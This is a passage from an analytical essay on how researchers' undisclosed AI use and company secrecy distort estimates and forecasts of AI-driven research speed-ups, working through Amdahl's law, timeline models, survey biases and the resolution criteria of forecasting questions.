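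METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x. With that range, the same calculation gives a multiplier between 1.24 and 2.6. This kind of error carries over into forecasts, as does any error from undisclosed AI use.

### How the share of work and the speed-up combine

To forecast automated research, an analyst needs the share of research work that AI helps with, how much faster that work goes, and how quickly both are growing. The first two combine as:

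overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Here *a* is the share of work that AI assists, measured by how long it would take without AI, and *k* is the speed-up on that share. Unassisted work still takes 1 − *a* of the original time, and assisted work takes *a*/*k*. The formula, Amdahl's law, comes from computer engineering.

Suppose AI makes assisted work three times as fast. If researchers disclose using it for 10% of their work, the estimated overall speed-up is 1/(0.9 + 0.033) ≈ 1.07, a gain of 7%. If hidden use brings the true share to 60%, the actual speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 1.67, a gain of 67%.

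It is easy to put the wrong share into the formula. In the second case, a project that used to take 100 hours now takes 60, and researchers spend 20 of those on assisted work. If asked what share of their time involves AI, they would honestly answer 33%. Using 33% as *a* in the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.29.

Unassisted work limits the gain however large *k* is. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, with human review becoming the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

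But the formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. A commenter on Kwa's post about Anthropic considers a company whose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and whose other work is a strict bottleneck. However fast coding became, these researchers could at most double their code output without writing code they didn't need. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code as before, so they must have changed what they work on or written a lot of low-value code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

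### What current models assume

The AI Futures Project's simple model, with its three inputs, skips the share of work and starts from the speed-up of programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that this speed-up minus 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate. The wait until a company would rather fire its programmers than give up AI for coding is then:

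months = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) / (speed-up today − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates of a 2x speedup today, a five-month doubling time and a 20x threshold give 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| 3x today | December 2027 |
| 1.5x today | October 2028 |
| 1.04x today | April 2030 |
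| Doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 7 months | February 2029 |
| Threshold of 32x | September 2028 |

If today's true gain is half the estimate, the date is only one doubling time, or five months, later. The 1.04x comes from METR's second trial and is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. He puts today's figure higher partly because some people and tasks were missing from that trial, and partly because Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April.

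Kwa's simpler model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), uses the automated share of work, *a*, directly. It treats automated tasks as taking no time, which reduces Amdahl's law to 1/(1 − *a*). Kwa assumed that AI could automate 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33x to 2x. The share then rises along an S-shaped curve as *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows.

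In Kwa's tests, the date of 99% automation depended most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The starting share mattered much less.

A rough calculation shows why. Kwa puts annual growth at 2.6-fold for computing power and 5-fold for software efficiency, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If effective compute must grow 20-fold, near the middle of Kwa's range, to raise automation from 50% to 73%, then going from 50% to 99% takes about 5.4 years at a constant growth rate. Starting from 25% adds only 1.3 years. If the requirement is instead 4.5-fold or 67-fold, the ends of the range, going from 50% to 99% takes 2.7 or 7.5 years.

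Past forecast revisions show the same sensitivity to assumptions about speed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups along the way. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, for several reasons, including a drop in the estimated doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete from 5.5 months to about four.

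### When the level is wrong and when the trend is wrong

Suppose only a sixth of AI-assisted work is visible, and visible AI-assisted work rises from 5% to 10% of all work in a year. The true share then rises from 30% to 60%. Both double, so a constant hidden fraction doesn't distort the estimated growth rate of AI use.

Even a constant hidden fraction distorts the estimated growth of the speed-up, because Amdahl's law is nonlinear. With k = 3, the gain calculated from visible use roughly doubles, from 3.4% to 7.1%, while the true gain rises about 2.7-fold, from 25% to 67%. The hidden fraction also can't stay constant for long, because if the visible share rose to 20%, the true share would have to be 120%.

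Disclosures also grow when researchers become more willing to admit that they use AI:

growth in disclosures = growth in use × growth in candour

In He and Bu's sample, disclosures rose about 43-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, doubling every 4.4 months. If use grew tenfold, it doubled only every 7.2 months, and *candour*, the share of users who disclose, grew 4.3-fold. In that case, a forecaster who extrapolated from the disclosures would greatly overestimate how fast AI use will spread.

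The 43-fold figure is rough. He and Bu's starting rate of 0.01% is rounded, so the growth could have been from 29-fold to 86-fold. But use can't exceed 100%, which limits how much of the growth it can explain. If 5% of authors already used AI in early 2023, use could have grown at most 20-fold, and the share of users who disclosed it must have at least doubled to produce a 43-fold rise.

To separate growth in AI use from growth in candour, an analyst needs an independent measure of use at both dates, corrected for false positives. Suppose a detector's estimate rises from 3% to 17%, and two percentage points of each estimate are false positives. Without the correction, use seems to have grown less than sixfold and candour nearly eightfold. With it, use grew 15-fold, from 1% to 15%, and candour about threefold.

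In staff surveys at Anthropic, reported coding speed-ups rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Lifland and colleagues think employees probably overestimate the speed-up, but argue that the trend is still informative unless the bias has been growing.

How the error affects the trend depends on what stays constant. If staff always report twice the true gain, the true speed-ups were 1.125x and 2.5x, and the gain still grew 12-fold. If they always report 1.2 times the true speed-up, the true figures were about 1.04x and 3.3x, and the gain grew 56-fold, so the true trend is steeper than the reported one. But if staff have become more willing to credit Claude over time, the true trend is flatter than the reported one.

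### When hidden use makes a forecast too high

When a study compares AI users with non-users, hidden use usually shrinks the measured effect, so correcting for it usually raises the estimate. But when an analyst already knows how much total output has risen, finding more AI use behind that rise lowers the estimated gain per use.

Suppose a field works 1.25 times as fast as it would without AI, and records indicate that AI assists 30% of the work. Amdahl's law then implies that assisted work goes three times as fast. If AI actually assists 60% of the work, the overall speed-up is still 1.25, but the implied speed-up on assisted work falls from 3 to 1.5.

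This matters most in forecasts. If AI later assists all the work but gets no better at it, an analyst would forecast an overall speed-up of 3 from the first estimate but only 1.5 from the second. Hidden use makes the first forecast too high because researchers are already using AI for work that the analyst expects it to speed up later.

Hidden AI use also leads analysts to credit people with work that AI did. Suppose researchers would finish 100 projects a year without AI, but finish 115 in 2025 and 140 in 2026. An analyst who thinks nobody used AI in 2025 will take 115 as the unaided baseline and calculate an uplift of 22% for 2026, when it is really 40%. The analyst will also think uplift rose from zero to 22% in one year, a more sudden start than really occurred.

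Undisclosed AI use can also distort the human baselines used to measure AI's abilities. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks AI can complete by how long they take human experts. If a task would take an expert ten hours without AI, but the expert secretly uses AI and finishes in five, it counts as a five-hour task. If this happened with every task, the measured horizon would be half the true one. With a doubling time of four months, forecasters would think AI was four months behind its actual level.

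Even a company may not know how much of its progress came from people. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for the jump in ability that came with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly. If those people forgot or played down a model's help, Anthropic's account overstates how fast researchers work unaided and understates AI's contribution.

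### Forecasts that depend on someone admitting AI's role

A forecasting question needs *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding what happened. If the criteria rely on a public statement, forecasters have to predict both what AI will do and whether anyone will report it.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions and grades them on dated public evidence. By August 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research also judged this prediction, using AI's share of the code that programmers commit to the relevant repositories. Under that rule, code that a programmer pasted from a chatbot counts as human-written unless someone traces it.

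Even a correct verdict is weak evidence about uplift. In its adjudication, Redwood guesses that AI writing 90% of the code would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

| What people forecast | What settles it | Likely effect of hidden use |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | Public evidence, or the share of committed code | "No" too often |
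| Share of work tasks that AI assists | An estimate of use | Figure too low |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Who gets credit for the solution | Date too late |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | The test result | Almost none |
| A superhuman AI researcher | What a company would prefer to give up | Outsiders can't tell |

Suppose AI supplies the main idea for a major theorem once a year on average, at random times, and four in ten of the mathematicians involved disclose it. The chance of at least one such theorem within a year is 63%, but the chance of at least one with a disclosure is only 33%. A forecaster who estimates AI's contribution correctly but answers 63% to a question that requires disclosure is therefore 30 percentage points too high. If the question resolves on a company's announcement, the forecast can be too low, because the company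 may overstate AI's role.

Anthropic's own threshold shows how much can depend on wording. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

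A question on whether Anthropic would report a doubling in August would therefore have resolved "no". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not believe its work was going twice as fast. METR, which had seen the private version, wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

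Better resolution criteria would specify the data source and the unit in advance, such as the share of researchers' hours, measured by an outside auditor. They would also state what happens if nobody publishes anything. Resolving the question as "no" in that case would treat secrecy as evidence that AI did nothing. Annulling the question, or waiting a fixed time for late disclosures, would be better.

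### What AI companies could report

The highest-stakes forecasts concern a few companies whose research is largely secret. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Missing information can change the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimated acceleration at Anthropic rose from about 1.7x to 1.9x when it included recent internal models. He thinks that with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate.

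In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies publish three measurements: the share of their AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its systems so they can verify such figures.

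Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure is a share of work, not a speed-up. If those tasks took people no time and Claude didn't help with anything else, the overall speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Help with the other 74% would raise it. Time spent supervising Claude would lower it, and so would including tasks in the 26% that nobody would have bothered with before.

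Lifland and colleagues extrapolate Anthropic's chart of how automated its tasks have become, and get a date of late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. If whoever classifies the tasks becomes more willing to label them AI-led, automation will seem to be speeding up, just as it would if researchers became more open about using AI.

Several of the measures that Chan and colleagues recommend don't depend on anyone admitting AI use. These include the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. These measures can change for reasons other than AI use, such as cheaper chips, so Chan and colleagues recommend combining them with records of how researchers spend their time. Randomised trials of people and AI would help estimate the speed-up on each task.

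Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, but an average can understate the speedup at the company that matters most. If AI makes progress twice as fast at one company and 1.2 times as fast at four others, the average speedup is 1.36, but forecasting when the leader will automate its research requires the leader's own figure of 2.

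Companies would also have to use the same task categories. The research group Epoch AI proposes a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Researchers could report their uplift for each task, and companies could sort their usage logs into the same categories, such as writing experiment code or choosing the next experiment. Comparing the logs with the researchers' reports would reveal tasks for which staff under-report AI use.

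Some improvements would take almost no effort. After Anthropic published its fourfold estimate, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. It also asked Anthropic for a precisely defined estimate of how much AI speeds up labour, even if the company had to withhold some of the reasons. With these details, a forecaster could at least tell whether two surveys had used the same question.

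### Whether hidden use explains past forecasting errors

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

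| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
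| Work tasks that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

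These results don't link the errors to undisclosed use. Whether scientists admit to using AI affects the measured share of assisted tasks, but not test scores or revenue. If people hid some of their use, the true share was above 5.7% and the forecasters missed by more than it seems.

Todd gives two reasons for his early errors, neither of which involves disclosure. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

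Forecasters who saw that many scientists didn't mention AI might have concluded that it wasn't much use to those scientists. Someone could test this by asking forecasters what evidence they relied on, then checking whether those who relied on visible adoption made less accurate forecasts than those who relied on test scores.

Company secrecy is a more plausible cause of the surprise in November, since METR relied on data that outsiders had never seen. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, as Mowshowitz notes.

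Some forecasts also erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted faster measurable progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first put the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted one, then revised this to 75%. By August, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

### A procedure for carrying the uncertainty through

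An analyst who can't remove the error from hidden use can still show how much it matters.

1. **Set a range for each input.** These are the share of researchers who use AI for research, the share of a user's work that AI assists, and the speed-up on that work. Disclosures give a lower limit for the first. Usage logs can help with the second, such as the 207,000 research sessions with Claude in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), though they cover only one company's products. Experiments are the best source for the third.
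2. **Calculate the speed-up for a user** with Amdahl's law.
3. **Average it over the field.** If researchers work independently and would be equally productive without AI, the field's speed-up is 1 + share of users × (user's speed-up − 1).
4. **Change one input at a time**, keeping the others at their middle values.

The ranges below are only illustrative. With all three inputs at their middle values, a user works 1.25 times as fast and the field moves about 1.18 times as fast.

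| Input | Low | Middle | High | Field's speed-up, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who use AI for research | 50% | 70% | 90% | 1.13 to 1.23 |
| Share of a user's work that AI assists | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.05 to 1.35 |
| Speed-up on that work | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 1.08 to 1.22 |

The field's speed-up is 1.02 if all three inputs are low and 1.6 if all three are high. These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, but one record may distort several inputs at once. Researchers who hide their use of AI may also use it for more of their work, in which case the first two inputs are both too low.

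Data on total output can rule out some combinations of AI use and speed-up. Suppose the analyst is confident that AI has raised the field's output by no more than 25%. If 90% of researchers use AI for half their work, the speed-up on that work can't be more than about 1.8.

Lifland and colleagues did something similar with their full model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched their reading of METR's assessment. With a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because most futures that matched the November figure alone had faster growth. An analyst should therefore estimate the inputs for at least two dates, using the same definitions, and vary the trend separately from the level.

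In the table, varying the share of each user's work done with AI changes the estimate about three times as much as varying the share of researchers who use AI. With these ranges, even a perfect count of AI users would leave most of the uncertainty, and the analyst would learn more from records of how a few hundred researchers spend their time.
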